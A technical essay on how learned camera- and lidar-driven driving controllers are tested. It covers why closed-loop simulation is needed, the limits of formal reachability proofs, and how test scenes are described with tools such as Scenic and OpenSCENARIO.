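# Testing Camera- and Lidar-Driven Neural Driving Controllers in Open Environments

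## Why a sensor-driven controller has to be tested in closed loop

A learned driving controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into driving commands. At regular intervals it takes in an observation, which is the current output of the car's cameras or laser scanners, and produces either a steering and speed command or a short planned path for simpler software to follow. Engineers used to write such controllers by hand, from the mechanics of the car. A learned controller gets its behaviour from examples or from practice. Its rules are not written down, so engineers cannot look up the situations in which it will drive into a barrier and have to search for them. Papers in the field mostly call the controller a policy and the car it drives the ego vehicle.

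Engineers train the network by imitation learning or reinforcement learning, often using one after the other. In imitation learning, they record human drivers and adjust the network until its output matches what the humans did given the same observations. According to the survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, this is the dominant approach for driving. In reinforcement learning, the network acts by trial and error, and a reward formula scores the result. A starter formula in an NVIDIA tutorial adds up the progress made and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road and a hundredth of the distance from the path a human took. Neither method guarantees that the controller will behave well in situations that did not occur in training.

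### A small controller and a large one

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, trained a small neural driving controller by reinforcement learning. It has to drive a simulated car to the end of a winding track without touching the edges or any of the round obstacles. Once a second it receives a lidar image and the current steering angle, and sets the acceleration and how fast the wheels turn left or right.

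Lidar is a laser rangefinder that fires pulses of light in many directions in quick succession and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so if an echo arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the light has travelled 60 metres there and back, and the surface that reflected it is 30 metres away. The distance and the direction of the beam fix one point in space, and a full sweep gives a cloud of points. A network built for pictures needs a grid, which engineers commonly make in one of two ways. They can keep the sensor's viewpoint, with a row for each beam height, a column for each compass direction and the distance as the pixel's value. Or they can take the view from above, divide the ground around the car into small squares and mark the squares that returned an echo. Both kinds of image have holes, because a pulse stops at the first solid surface and whatever is behind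 it is missing. The images in the simulated car measure 100 by 50 pixels and cover the track ahead out to five car lengths and 72 degrees to either side.

At the other end of the scale is Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of camera-driven models. The version in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes video from two front cameras and the car's recent motion, generates a short written explanation of the coming manoeuvre, and plans roughly the next six seconds as 64 waypoints. NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and trained the model first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage still judged single plans against recorded drives, so the model did no driving in that stage. NVIDIA later trained Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model small enough for the computer inside a car, in a simulator on the consequences of its own actions. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models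 Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports a 48.9% gain in simulated driving over the best version without that step.

### The loop

The same three functions describe both controllers. Write $x$ for the state of the car (for the small one: position, heading, steering angle and speed), $e$ for the environment, which is everything outside the car that can affect the run, $z$ for the observation and $u$ for the command. In the model that Elimelech and colleagues use,

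$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, e), \qquad u = g(z), \qquad z = h(x, e).$$

Here $f$ describes the physics and gives the state's rate of change from the current state, the command and the environment. The controller $g$ receives only the observation. The sensor is $h$, and its output depends on where the car is and what surrounds it.

The car starts in state $x_0$, and the sensor returns $z_0 = h(x_0, e)$. The controller issues $u_0 = g(z_0)$, and under that command the car moves to a new state $x_1$. Only after this move can the sensor return a second observation, $z_1 = h(x_1, e)$. Because $x_1$ depends on $u_0$, the second observation depends on the controller, and by the fiftieth step the observation depends on 49 of the controller's earlier decisions.

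The controller's steering can noticeably change the lidar image. A post 20 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left is 2.9 degrees left of straight ahead. If the controller has let the car drift half a metre to the left, the angle is 1.4 degrees, and in a lidar image with a column every 0.2 degrees, the post appears seven columns away from where it would have been without the drift.

A tester cannot write a stream of observations in advance and feed it to the controller, because each observation depends on what the controller has already done. Almost no stream written this way could come from any drive. The controller might steer right on frame 10, for example, and frame 11 would show that the car had gone left. If the controller then misbehaves, the tester has learned nothing about driving. A stream recorded from a real drive is possible, but it stops being the right one as soon as the controller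 under test acts differently from the original driver. Many testing methods let the tester choose the input signal freely, which is reasonable for some systems. In a test of adaptive cruise control, the signal might be the position of the car in front, which testers can vary more or less as they like, unlike camera frames or lidar scans.

The tester can choose only the starting state $x_0$ and the environment $e$, which together make up a scene. If the sensors and motors are free of noise, the scene determines everything that follows. A simulator takes the scene and computes the car's path and the observations step by step, so the observations are now an output of the test instead of an input. A checker then decides whether the run was acceptable.

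The change also makes the input much smaller. A run on the longest track in that experiment takes about 90 control steps. Each scan is 100 by 50 pixels, so a run's observations contain 90 × 5,000 = 450,000 values, and nearly all combinations of those values are impossible. The scene has a fixed track, a fixed start and three movable obstacles with two coordinates each, so six numbers describe it. Any six that put the obstacles on the track make a valid test. Testing every combination is still impractical, since a hundred settings for each coordinate gives a trillion combinations, but the space can be searched. With moving traffic, the input grows to a scenario, which also specifies how the other road users act over time.

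The drawback is that every test needs software that can produce sensor data, as the car moves, for places it has not been yet.

### What replaying a recording misses

Closed-loop testing is difficult enough that much of the field has tried to avoid it. In an open-loop test, the controller receives recorded observations, its commands change nothing, and the tester compares the controller's planned path with the one the human drove. The data are real, and thousands of frames can run in parallel. In a closed-loop test, the commands move the car, and the next observation comes from the car's new position. These steps have to run in sequence, and outside a simulator the test is expensive, dangerous and hard to repeat.

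The traditional open-loop score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned path and the recorded one. Aside from the lack of feedback, this score can favour a dangerous plan over a safe one. *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), from the driving-research group KE:SAI, gives an example in which the recorded human drove at 100 km/h. A controller that stays in the lane but plans to drive at 70 km/h falls behind the recording by more than 8 metres every second, and its error is 18.75 metres. A controller that keeps the human's speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an error of only 0.90 metres, about a twentieth of the safe plan's.

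Open-loop testing lacks feedback, which is harder to fix than a flawed scoring method because it hides errors that compound. Imitation training treats each frame as an independent sample from human driving, but a controller on the road influences its own observations, as *RoaD* (2025) explains. A small steering error takes the car to a place slightly unlike anything in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger. To address this, *RoaD* trained the controller further on its own simulated drives, which raised its driving score by 41% and cut collisions by 54%.

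Speed is a second example. In ordinary driving, the present speed predicts most of the future speed, so a network can do well in training by keeping its current speed. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the resulting copycat problem, in which the controller keeps its speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. In a recording, the controller receives the speed of a human who has already begun to brake, a hint it won't get when it is driving.

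A side experiment in *Alpamayo-R1* gives the clearest measurement of the gap between results on recordings and results in closed loop. NVIDIA compared two models of the same size, trained on the same data, that differed in how they produced the planned path. The first output discrete symbols, and the second output a smooth sequence of accelerations and curvatures. On recordings they were close. The best of six sampled plans lay on average 0.68 metres from the human's path for the first model and 0.64 metres for the second. When they drove in NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim, the first covered 0.59 km between at-fault incidents and the second 1.27 km. The margins are wide (±0.17 and ±0.34), so the factor of two is rough, but it would have been hard to predict from a four-centimetre difference on recordings. The likely reason is jerkiness, since only 44% of the first model's plans kept acceleration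 within a comfortable range, against 97% of the second's. A jerky plan can stay close to the recorded path on average and still drive poorly when executed.

Controllers with similar open-loop errors sometimes have similar closed-loop scores too. NVIDIA's much larger Alpamayo 2 Super and the earlier Alpamayo 1.5 had errors of 0.911 and 0.916 metres on recordings, and scored 1.50 ± 0.13 and 1.37 ± 0.10 in closed loop. But a tester cannot tell from the open-loop errors alone whether the closed-loop scores will be close.

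Feedback, rather than the quality of the simulated images, seems to be the main cause of the larger errors in closed loop. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three controllers both real and simulated camera images from the same recorded drives, and the prediction error hardly changed. When one of the three, UniAD, drove for itself in the simulator, its error grew well beyond the open-loop figure as it predicted further ahead. This evidence is not conclusive, because the simulated images were good along the recorded path but may get worse as the car strays from it.

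Larger comparisons also find that displacement error is a poor predictor of closed-loop performance, but other open-loop scores can predict it better. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tested 83 planners in both open and closed loop and found almost no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop performance. Those planners received the true positions of other road users instead of sensor data, so the result applies only indirectly to camera-driven controllers. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight end-to-end methods and also found no significant correlation for displacement error (−0.36, p = 0.43). However, a score that simulates the planned path for a few seconds and checks it for collisions, road departures and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results. This result comes from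 only eight methods, some of which still ranked differently in closed loop.

So an open-loop score is a sensible, quick filter for comparing how well several controllers drive on average. But a tester usually wants to know in which scenes one particular controller fails, and a correlation between averages does not show that.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that closed-loop results depend on the simulator's physics and on chance events in the scenario. They also depend on how much of the loop is closed. In the *Alpamayo-R1* tests, the other cars followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did, so a car in the next lane would not have made room for a lane change, though a human driver might have.

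### Three tasks a tester can set

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three jobs that people tend to lump together as "testing". Write $s$ for a scene, $R(s)$ for the run it produces and $\psi$ for the set of runs that satisfy the specification, the precise statement of what a run must and must not do. The first job is falsification, which means finding any failure at all:

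$$\text{find } s \text{ such that } R(s) \notin \psi.$$

Such a scene, with its run, is a counterexample. The next job needs a probability model $p(s)$ of how often each scene turns up in the world, and asks for the likeliest failure:

$$\arg\max_s \; p(s) \quad \text{such that } R(s) \notin \psi.$$

The last is to estimate how probable failure is overall, which is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the run fails and 0 when it does not:

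$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{R(s) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

Suppose a controller fails in exactly two scenes, one that comes up on 1 drive in 10,000 and one that comes up on 1 in 1,000,000. Falsification succeeds if it finds either scene. The most likely failure is the first scene, and the failure probability $P_{\text{fail}}$ is the sum of the two probabilities, 0.000101. Falsification may be enough for a developer hunting for bugs, and it does not need a probability model $p$. A regulator deciding whether to allow the car on the road wants $P_{\text{fail}}$, which is only as good as the model $p$ used to compute it. Falsification cannot provide this number, because even a thousand counterexamples do not show how often the car will crash, and a search that finds none does not show that $P_{\text{fail}}$ is small.

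### What an open environment adds

The six-number scene was simplified to exactly three obstacles, all round and the same size. Real roads are open environments, where the number and kinds of objects are not fixed in advance. At a hundred settings per coordinate, each further obstacle multiplies the number of combinations by 10,000. That growth is a familiar problem, but it is more awkward that the number of coordinates now varies from scene to scene, because many standard search methods need it to be fixed. Elimelech and colleagues had to replace their flexible collection of obstacles with three fixed slots before they could run one of the usual optimisers.

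Each of the three tasks gets harder. A falsification search has to choose the number and kinds of objects before it can choose their positions. The probability model has to cover the chance of meeting a particular combination of objects, such as two parked vans and a loose dog, as well as their positions, and there is little data on such combinations. $P_{\text{fail}}$ counts only failures involving the kinds of object that the modelers thought to include.

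## How far mathematical proof reaches

A proof that a controller is safe would cover every scene in a stated range, which no search can do, so it makes sense to consider whether a proof is possible before turning to testing. Such proofs are sometimes possible for small networks in exactly described environments.

The usual technique is reachability analysis, which covers a whole set of starting states at once, while a simulation follows one run from a single state. The analyst calculates a set that contains every state the car could be in one time step later, and repeats this until the end of the run. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, none of the infinitely many runs from the starting set can fail.

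### One step of the calculation

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analysed a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The state is only two numbers, the distance $d$ to the obstacle in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and another turns that estimate and the speed into a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and in that time the state changes to

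$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u).$$

Suppose the starting set, or cell, contains all distances from 20 to 20.2 metres and all speeds from 10 to 10.1 m/s. One step then has four parts:

1. **Bound the observations.** The analyst calculates a set that contains every image the camera could return from anywhere in the cell.
2. **Bound the network's output.** Pushing that set through the network's layers gives a range of commands, say 0.4 to 0.6.
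3. **Propagate the dynamics.** The lowest possible new speed combines the slowest start with the hardest braking and comes to 9.71 m/s. The highest is 9.87 m/s. The new distance lies between 19.49 and 19.70 metres.
4. **Check for overlap.** If the new box contains no collision, it becomes the starting set for the next step.

The box must contain every state the car can reach, though it may also contain some it can't. If the box contains no unsafe states, this proves the cell safe. If it does contain unsafe states, that may be a false alarm. A simulation from the cell that ends in a crash gives the analyst a counterexample. Otherwise the cell is unresolved, and the analyst can split it into smaller cells and try again.

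### Where the bounds loosen

In the example, the range of speeds grew from 0.10 to about 0.15 m/s in a single step. Some of that growth may be an artefact, because the calculation pairs the slowest start with the hardest braking even if the controller never brakes hardest there. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) call this one-step error in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. A second kind, multi-step error, comes from rounding the reachable set up to whole grid cells after each step, so the next step starts from a set that is already too big. To reduce both, they analysed the network and the car's motion as one function and chained several steps together before rounding. On an aircraft-taxiing problem, the older method produced a final set 175% larger than theirs.

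The bounds also loosen inside the network. The most common unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To keep the calculation manageable, the analyst replaces this bent line with the region between two straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, the usual upper line allows an output of 0.5 at an input of zero, where the true output is 0. Plain interval arithmetic is faster but less precise, because it does not account for how values depend on each other. If two units both carry the brightness of the same pixel, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but subtracting the intervals gives a range of −1 to 1.

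Cameras make this worse because a slight turn changes almost every pixel. If each pixel gets its own independent range, the set includes many images no camera could take. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the excess came from the image and the network rather than the physics. Across four control tasks, the average share was between 67% and 78%. It was lower for very small cells and reached 83% to 96% for the largest.

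Lidar poses a different problem, because a small change in a ray's angle can greatly change its reading. The reading to a flat wall is the perpendicular distance divided by the cosine of the angle between the ray and the perpendicular. With a wall 0.75 metres away, turning a ray from 10 to 11 degrees changes the reading by about 2 millimetres, but turning it from 80 to 81 degrees changes it by 48 centimetres. Near a corner, a small uncertainty about the car's position can also make it unclear which wall a ray will hit. The analyst has to follow each possibility separately, and the combinations multiply with the number of rays.

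### A racing car with a proof

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested how much of this a verification tool could handle, then ran the verified controllers on a real car. The car, a small F1/10 racer, drove around a square loop of hallways with 90-degree right turns. Its lidar had 1,081 rays, but the controllers used far fewer, and the researchers capped the lidar's range at 5 metres. The throttle was constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, so the network only steered.

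The team trained the networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units and received 21, 41 or 61 rays. The team wanted to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway, would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds. That is long enough to take one turn and get about halfway down the next hallway.

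The tool, Verisig, verified seven of the twelve networks with 21 rays. With 41 rays, it could handle only the smaller network, and verification of 2 of the 100 slices of the starting strip was still unfinished after 24 hours. The slices took an average of 3.3 hours each, or nearly two weeks of processor time in total. Verisig could not verify either network with 61 rays. The neural network took up only about a tenth of the time, and the car's motion and the lidar geometry took up most of the rest.

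The researchers then tested each of the twelve 21-ray networks in the real hallway, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The car crashed in 11 of the 120 runs with the surfaces covered and in 44 of the 120 with them uncovered.

The table in Ivanov and colleagues' paper gives little support for their claim that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered hallway. The seven verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs there, and the five unverified networks were safe at about the same rate, in 45 of 50. Those five were not proven unsafe; the verification tool, Verisig, ran out of time or crashed on them. In the uncovered hallway, two of the verified networks were safe in only 2 of 20 runs, while the other five verified networks were safe in 45 of 50. Verisig had needed thinner slices of the starting strip to verify the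 two poor ones, which suggests that small changes in their input produced large changes in steering. This is weak evidence, though, because two networks that Verisig never finished verifying were each safe in 8 of 10 runs.

Reflections defeat the proof because it assumes that when the car is in a given cell, the reading is in a given range. Suppose a wall is 0.8 metres away and the model allows readings within a few centimetres of that. When the ray hits a shiny surface, it bounces away and the scanner registers no obstacle in that direction. The controller then receives an input outside the range the analyst covered, and the proof does not limit how it will steer.

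An analyst could widen the model so that any ray may go missing, but with 21 rays this allows about two million patterns of missing rays in every scan. Even then, a correct analysis would have shown that these controllers can crash. When the researchers removed five rays around the turn in simulation, 24% and 51% of runs were safe for two of the DDPG networks, and 75% and 83% for two of the TD3 networks. The researchers tried to train a network that could withstand such faults but failed.

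### Exact models of a known place

If the analyst knows the surroundings exactly, geometry can replace some of the loose bounds. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry did this in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) for a robot with lidar in a flat room with straight-edged obstacles. They divided the floor into regions within which each beam always hits the same edge. If the scanner never rotates, the point where a beam lands moves in proportion to the robot's movement within a region. The lidar image is therefore a linear function of position there, which removes the cosine problem.

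The researchers then worked out which regions the robot could move to from each region, marked the ones containing obstacles, and traced backwards to find every region from which the robot might collide. A robot that starts in any of the remaining regions will never hit an obstacle. The proof assumes linear motion and perfect lidar readings, and it applies only to that particular room, so moving one obstacle requires a new proof.

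With 298 beams, the partitioning produced 142,487 regions in under 90 seconds. The network was the bottleneck, since preparing the analysis for a single region took about two and a half hours for a network with one layer of roughly 700 units, and three and a half hours for one with only 62 units in three layers.

Camera images allow a different shortcut, because they are made of pixels and do not change if the camera moves by a tiny amount. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues divided the space in front of a simulated drone into regions from which the rendered image is identical. The controller must give the same command throughout a region, so they could run the network once per region instead of bounding its output. The colour images were 49 by 49 pixels. The proofs covered 9.5-metre flights past static, tree-like obstacles, starting from anywhere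 in a cube one centimetre across, with the camera always pointing the same way. Successful proofs took 3 to 40 minutes with the researchers' faster method.

Later methods allow the image to vary within a cell. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) splits a picture into its moving parts, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and calculates bounds on each pixel from the ways each part can rotate or shift. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds all the images a camera could take over a range of positions in a scene built from Gaussian splats, which are small, soft-edged blobs of colour in 3D. This bounds the observations in one known scene, but the analyst still has to account for the controller and the car's motion.

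### A network in place of the camera

Nobody has a complete geometric description of an ordinary street. Cai and colleagues point out that no one can write down the set of all images with a car 5 metres ahead, because the images also depend on the paint, the weather and whatever else is on the road. They replaced the camera with an image generator, a network that produces a picture from the car's state and some random numbers. The images this generator can produce for a distance of 5 metres form a precise set, which the analyst can bound like the output of any other network.

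The proof then applies to a car that receives generated images. Estornell and colleagues object that a learned generator may not produce some of the images a real camera would return, in which case the calculated sets are not true outer bounds. Researchers who use generators accept this limit. They measure how closely the generated images match the originals but cannot guarantee a close match.

The studies disagree about how to handle the image generator's random inputs. These numbers have no physical meaning, so the analyst has to allow a wide range of them, which loosens the bounds. Geng and colleagues removed them, leaving exactly one image for each state, and the range of possible safety margins became between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. But a generator with one image per state shows only one kind of light and weather, so the proof covers no others. Akinwande and colleagues put the variation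 back as physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. This seems the better compromise, because a reader can tell which conditions the proof includes.

For the braking car, they divided the starting distances and speeds into a grid of 10,000 cells. Using an earlier generator of 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failing run in each of the other 3,464. Cai and colleagues had left 38% of the same grid unresolved. Analysing the whole grid took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor (GPU), including about 880 hours on the last fifth of the cells. With colour images from their own generator, they had resolved just over 80% of the cells after 550 hours, and nearly all the others had not yet been analysed.

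The colour result uses a simpler distance-estimating network than the original benchmark, whose network used attention, the mechanism behind most current large models. In ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original, but the original network's distance estimates had less than half the error.

### The largest cases so far

Ivanov's 41 lidar rays and networks of about 250 units no longer mark the limit of what tools can handle, at least for cameras. Geng and colleagues analysed controllers that take greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels, or 9,216 values. But on a braking task in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, 56% of the starting set was still unresolved at their 800-second time limit.

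In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) bounded the output of the largest network, a steering network with 101,888 ReLU units. They reached that size by leaving out the control loop. At each of 133 points along a simulated road, they blended a clear image with one in fog, at night or in low sun. A single number from 0 to 1 sets the strength of the blend, so the verifier had one unknown instead of thousands of pixels. They then bounded the average steering error along the road and compared it with a tolerance of about 0.8 degrees. An error of that size takes the car out of its lane if it lasts 1.85 seconds at 20 mph. They fitted the 1.85-second constant to earlier drives.

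On a highway, the results matched the simulated drives in every case. On a second road, a network trained only in clear weather had an error of 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the tested conditions, but the error at 0.41 does not explain the crash, because the car left its lane in full fog, where the calculated error was acceptable. Feedback is a more likely cause, because once the car drifted, it received images that were not among the 133 images.

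These inputs are still small. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, while one frame from an ordinary high-definition camera has about six million. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that the public evidence for end-to-end driving systems still consists mostly of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

The environment limits proof more than the image does. The braking grid divides each of two numbers into a hundred steps. At the same resolution, the six-number scenes of Elimelech and colleagues' lidar controller would need a trillion cells. These would take about 100 billion GPU-hours at the greyscale proof's average time per cell. Cleverer splitting would help, but it would have to cut that time by a factor of around a million to be practical. An open environment would also require a separate analysis for each combination of number and kind of objects, each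 with a model of how those objects appear to the sensor.

Akinwande and colleagues began their procedure by running simulations with randomly sampled starting states and image conditions before trying to prove anything. This stage required the fewest resources and found most of the failing runs. It is also the only stage a tester can still carry out for a large controller in an open environment.

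## Describing the environments to test in

To simulate randomly chosen scenes, a tester first has to define the set to choose from. The tester describes the scenes in terms of roads, cars, pedestrians and weather, and the simulator renders the images. The description has to specify both what may vary and which combinations make sense. If a tester placed 12 cars uniformly at random, some would face sideways or backwards and others would overlap, as Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scenic*.

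### Parameters and elements

Elimelech and colleagues divide an environment's variables into parameters and elements. Parameters, such as the shape of the track, are variables that every environment needs and that affect the car's observations or motion wherever it is. Elements, such as obstacles, are optional, and the car can observe them only from some places. The tester groups elements by kind into collections and can set a minimum or maximum number of elements for each collection. A variable may be a number, a category, a function or a model that changes over time, so a walking pedestrian can be an element.

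Their obstructed track has three parameters and one collection:

$$e = \big(c,\; [x_{\text{start}}, x_{\text{end}}],\; w,\; \{(x_1, y_1, r_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n, r_n)\}\big)$$

Here $c$ is the curve of the centre line, the interval gives the track's start and end, and $w$ is its width. Each obstacle is a circle with a position and a radius, and there can be any number $n$ of them. In the hardest experiment, the curve was $0.8 \sin x$, the track ran from 0 to $7\pi$ with a width of 1.6, and there were three obstacles of radius 0.1. The tester can add a fourth obstacle by adding another triple, without changing anything else.

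The division also saves computing time. If the tester moves an obstacle near the end of the track, the run stays the same until the car gets close enough to detect the change, so the simulator can reuse the earlier part. A change to the track's shape, however, can alter the run from the first observation.

For an ordinary junction, the parameters might be the road map, the weather, the time of day and the timing of the traffic lights. One collection of elements would hold moving vehicles, each with a type, a lane, a distance from the junction and a speed. Others would hold parked vehicles, pedestrians and loose objects. Some variables could be either parameters or elements. Water on the road is a parameter if rain has covered the whole map, and an element if it is a single puddle.

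### What a fixed list of numbers leaves out

Some search tools need a fixed number of variables, including the sampler in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The sampler takes a fixed-length list of numbers, splits the range of each number into buckets and counts the failures from each bucket.

A vector of fixed length is enough to describe the environment when the question is narrow. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) describes encounters with a pedestrian or cyclist by five numbers: the car's speed, the other person's speed, the angle of approach, the starting distance and the time of appearance. This vector cannot represent a second pedestrian.

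Chandra Shekar and Arab's results also show how misleading a coverage figure can be. They divided the ranges of their five variables into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, ran 1,024 simulations and reported 100% coverage because at least one run had used each bin. Nine well-chosen runs would also have reached 100%, since no variable has more than nine bins. The bins allow 15,120 combinations, and 1,024 runs can test at most 7% of them. They separately report testing 87% of the combinations they had identified as high-risk. That figure is more useful, but it still covers only those five variables.

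A tester can represent an open environment as a fixed-length vector by reserving slots for objects. Suppose there are ten slots, each with five numbers: a switch for present or absent, the kind of object, two coordinates and a heading. Every scene is then a list of 50 numbers, but if only one object is present, 36 of them have no effect on the run, and a search tool may waste simulations changing them. Ten objects can also fill the slots in about 3.6 million orders that all describe the same scene, and a tool that compares scenes slot by slot will treat them as different. If 1 stands for a van, 2 for a dog and 3 for a traffic cone, a tool that relies on similar numbers giving similar results will treat the dog as something between a van and a cone. The vector also cannot represent a scene with more than ten objects.

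The allowed vectors usually also have to form a box, meaning that each number has its own range regardless of the others. Positions on the curved track do not form a box, because the allowed values of $y$ depend on $x$. Elimelech and colleagues therefore had to replace the coordinates with the distance along the track and the closeness to its right edge. This works on a single track but is harder at a junction, where lanes split, merge and cross.

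Testers can also write a separate description for each combination of objects and search each one with a fixed vector. Fremont and colleagues did this for scenes with one, two, three and four cars. But allowing zero to four objects of each of three kinds would take 125 descriptions, and they would have to divide the simulation budget among them.

### Writing a scene as a program

Fremont and colleagues created Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for describing scenes. A programmer can give a variable a range or a list of options instead of a single value, and Scenic draws a new value each time it generates a scene. One short program can therefore define a probability distribution over many scenes, and Scenic can pass the scenes it generates to a driving simulator such as CARLA.

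The program below generates scenes in which the car under test approaches a junction and someone has parked badly.

```
param map = localPath('Town05.xodr')                  # the road map
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'HardRainNoon')  # sun or rain, 50:50
model scenic.simulators.carla.model                   # definitions for CARLA

# Pick any four-way junction, and any lane that leads into it
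junction = Uniform(*filter(lambda i: i.is4Way, network.intersections))
lane = Uniform(*junction.incomingLanes)
ego = new Car on lane.centerline                      # the car under test

# Pick a point on the curb and park a car there at an angle
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
parked = new Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing Range(10, 20) deg relative to roadDirection

require (distance to junction) < 30                   # always true
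require[0.5] (distance from parked to junction) < 10  # true at least half the time
```

The map and the weather are parameters, and the parked car is an element. The tester specifies the car's position relative to the curb, without having to work out map coordinates. Scenic looks up the curb's direction and the chosen car model's width, then places the car with its side half a metre from the curb. The car's angle is relative to the direction of traffic at that point, so the same line of code works on any street.

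The first `require` line is a hard constraint, which every scene must meet, and the second is a soft constraint, which must hold with at least a given probability. Scenic also has built-in constraints, including a ban on overlapping objects. It generates scenes by rejection sampling, as described in its *Scene Generation* guide. For each scene, Scenic first selects at random which soft constraints to enforce. It then draws all the random values, ignoring the constraints, and checks the result. If the scene breaks an enforced constraint, Scenic discards it and draws again.

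This method samples from exactly the distribution the tester described, restricted to valid scenes. It can be slow, because if a fraction $a$ of the draws is valid, a scene takes $1/a$ draws on average. Fremont and colleagues needed at most several hundred draws per scene, or a few seconds, for all the reasonable programs they tried. They could cut the number by a factor of three or more by ruling out in advance positions that cannot be valid. For example, if a car must be fully on the road, its centre cannot be right at the road's edge.

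Crowded scenes are harder to sample. If each of ten objects has a 50% chance of landing in an acceptable position, only about one draw in a thousand is valid. By default, Scenic 2 stopped with an error after 2,000 invalid draws, which would happen about 14% of the time at that rate.

Rejection can also distort the mix of scenes. Suppose a generator redraws the number of objects on every attempt, with two as likely as ten, and each object has a 50% chance of being valid. A quarter of the two-object draws are then valid, but only 1 in 1,024 of the ten-object draws, so two-object scenes become 256 times as common as ten-object scenes. A tester who wants busy junctions can avoid this by fixing the number of objects first and redrawing only their positions.

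Scenic only partly solves the problem of varying the number of objects. Its `if` statements and loops cannot depend on random values, a restriction that makes sampling faster, so a program cannot draw a random number and create that many pedestrians in a loop. The tester can instead write several smaller scenarios and let the software choose among them at random, as Scenic's *Composing Scenarios* guide describes. The number and kinds of objects can then vary only within the options the tester has written.

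A tester turns a scene into a scenario by giving the other road users behaviours. In a junction program from *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a second car follows its lane at a target speed between 7 and 10 metres per second. The program also scripts the ego vehicle, and a tester would replace that script with the controller under test.

Describing scenes in meaningful terms also helps explain failures. Fremont and colleagues tested a network that draws boxes around cars in single images. Its precision, the share of its boxes that were correct, was 85.7% at noon in the sun and 72.8% at midnight in the rain. In one image, the network mistook a single car for three, so its precision there was 33%. The researchers then varied that scene one feature at a time. Changing the car's model and colour raised the precision to 80%, while changing the background raised it only to 51%.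 Later variations suggested that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also contributed. This network only detected cars, but a tester can use the same method on scenes where a driving controller fails.

### From a sentence to a runnable test

Engineers commonly distinguish four levels of detail in a scenario. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC*, trace the idea to PEGASUS, a research project on automated driving. An overtaking manoeuvre might look like this at each level:

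| Level | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car overtakes a slower one. |
| Abstract | Car A starts behind car B in the same lane, moves to a lane on B's left, and ends up ahead of B in B's lane. |
| Logical | The same, with a starting gap of 10 to 20 metres and a speed for B of 15 to 25 metres per second. |
| Concrete | The same, with a gap of 14 metres, a speed of 20 metres per second and a full path for each car. |

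A simulator can run only the concrete version. The other versions are shorter and cover more cases, but someone or something has to fill in the details.

OpenSCENARIO, a family of standards from the industry body ASAM, has separate languages for different levels of abstraction. OpenSCENARIO XML specifies each manoeuvre and what triggers it, so a simulator can execute the file directly. In the more abstract OpenSCENARIO DSL, also known as version 2.0, the tester states what must be true at the start and end of each stage and leaves open how the cars get there. The language does not include a method for finding runs that meet these conditions, and Bartocci and colleagues built RoadLogic to do this with open-source software.

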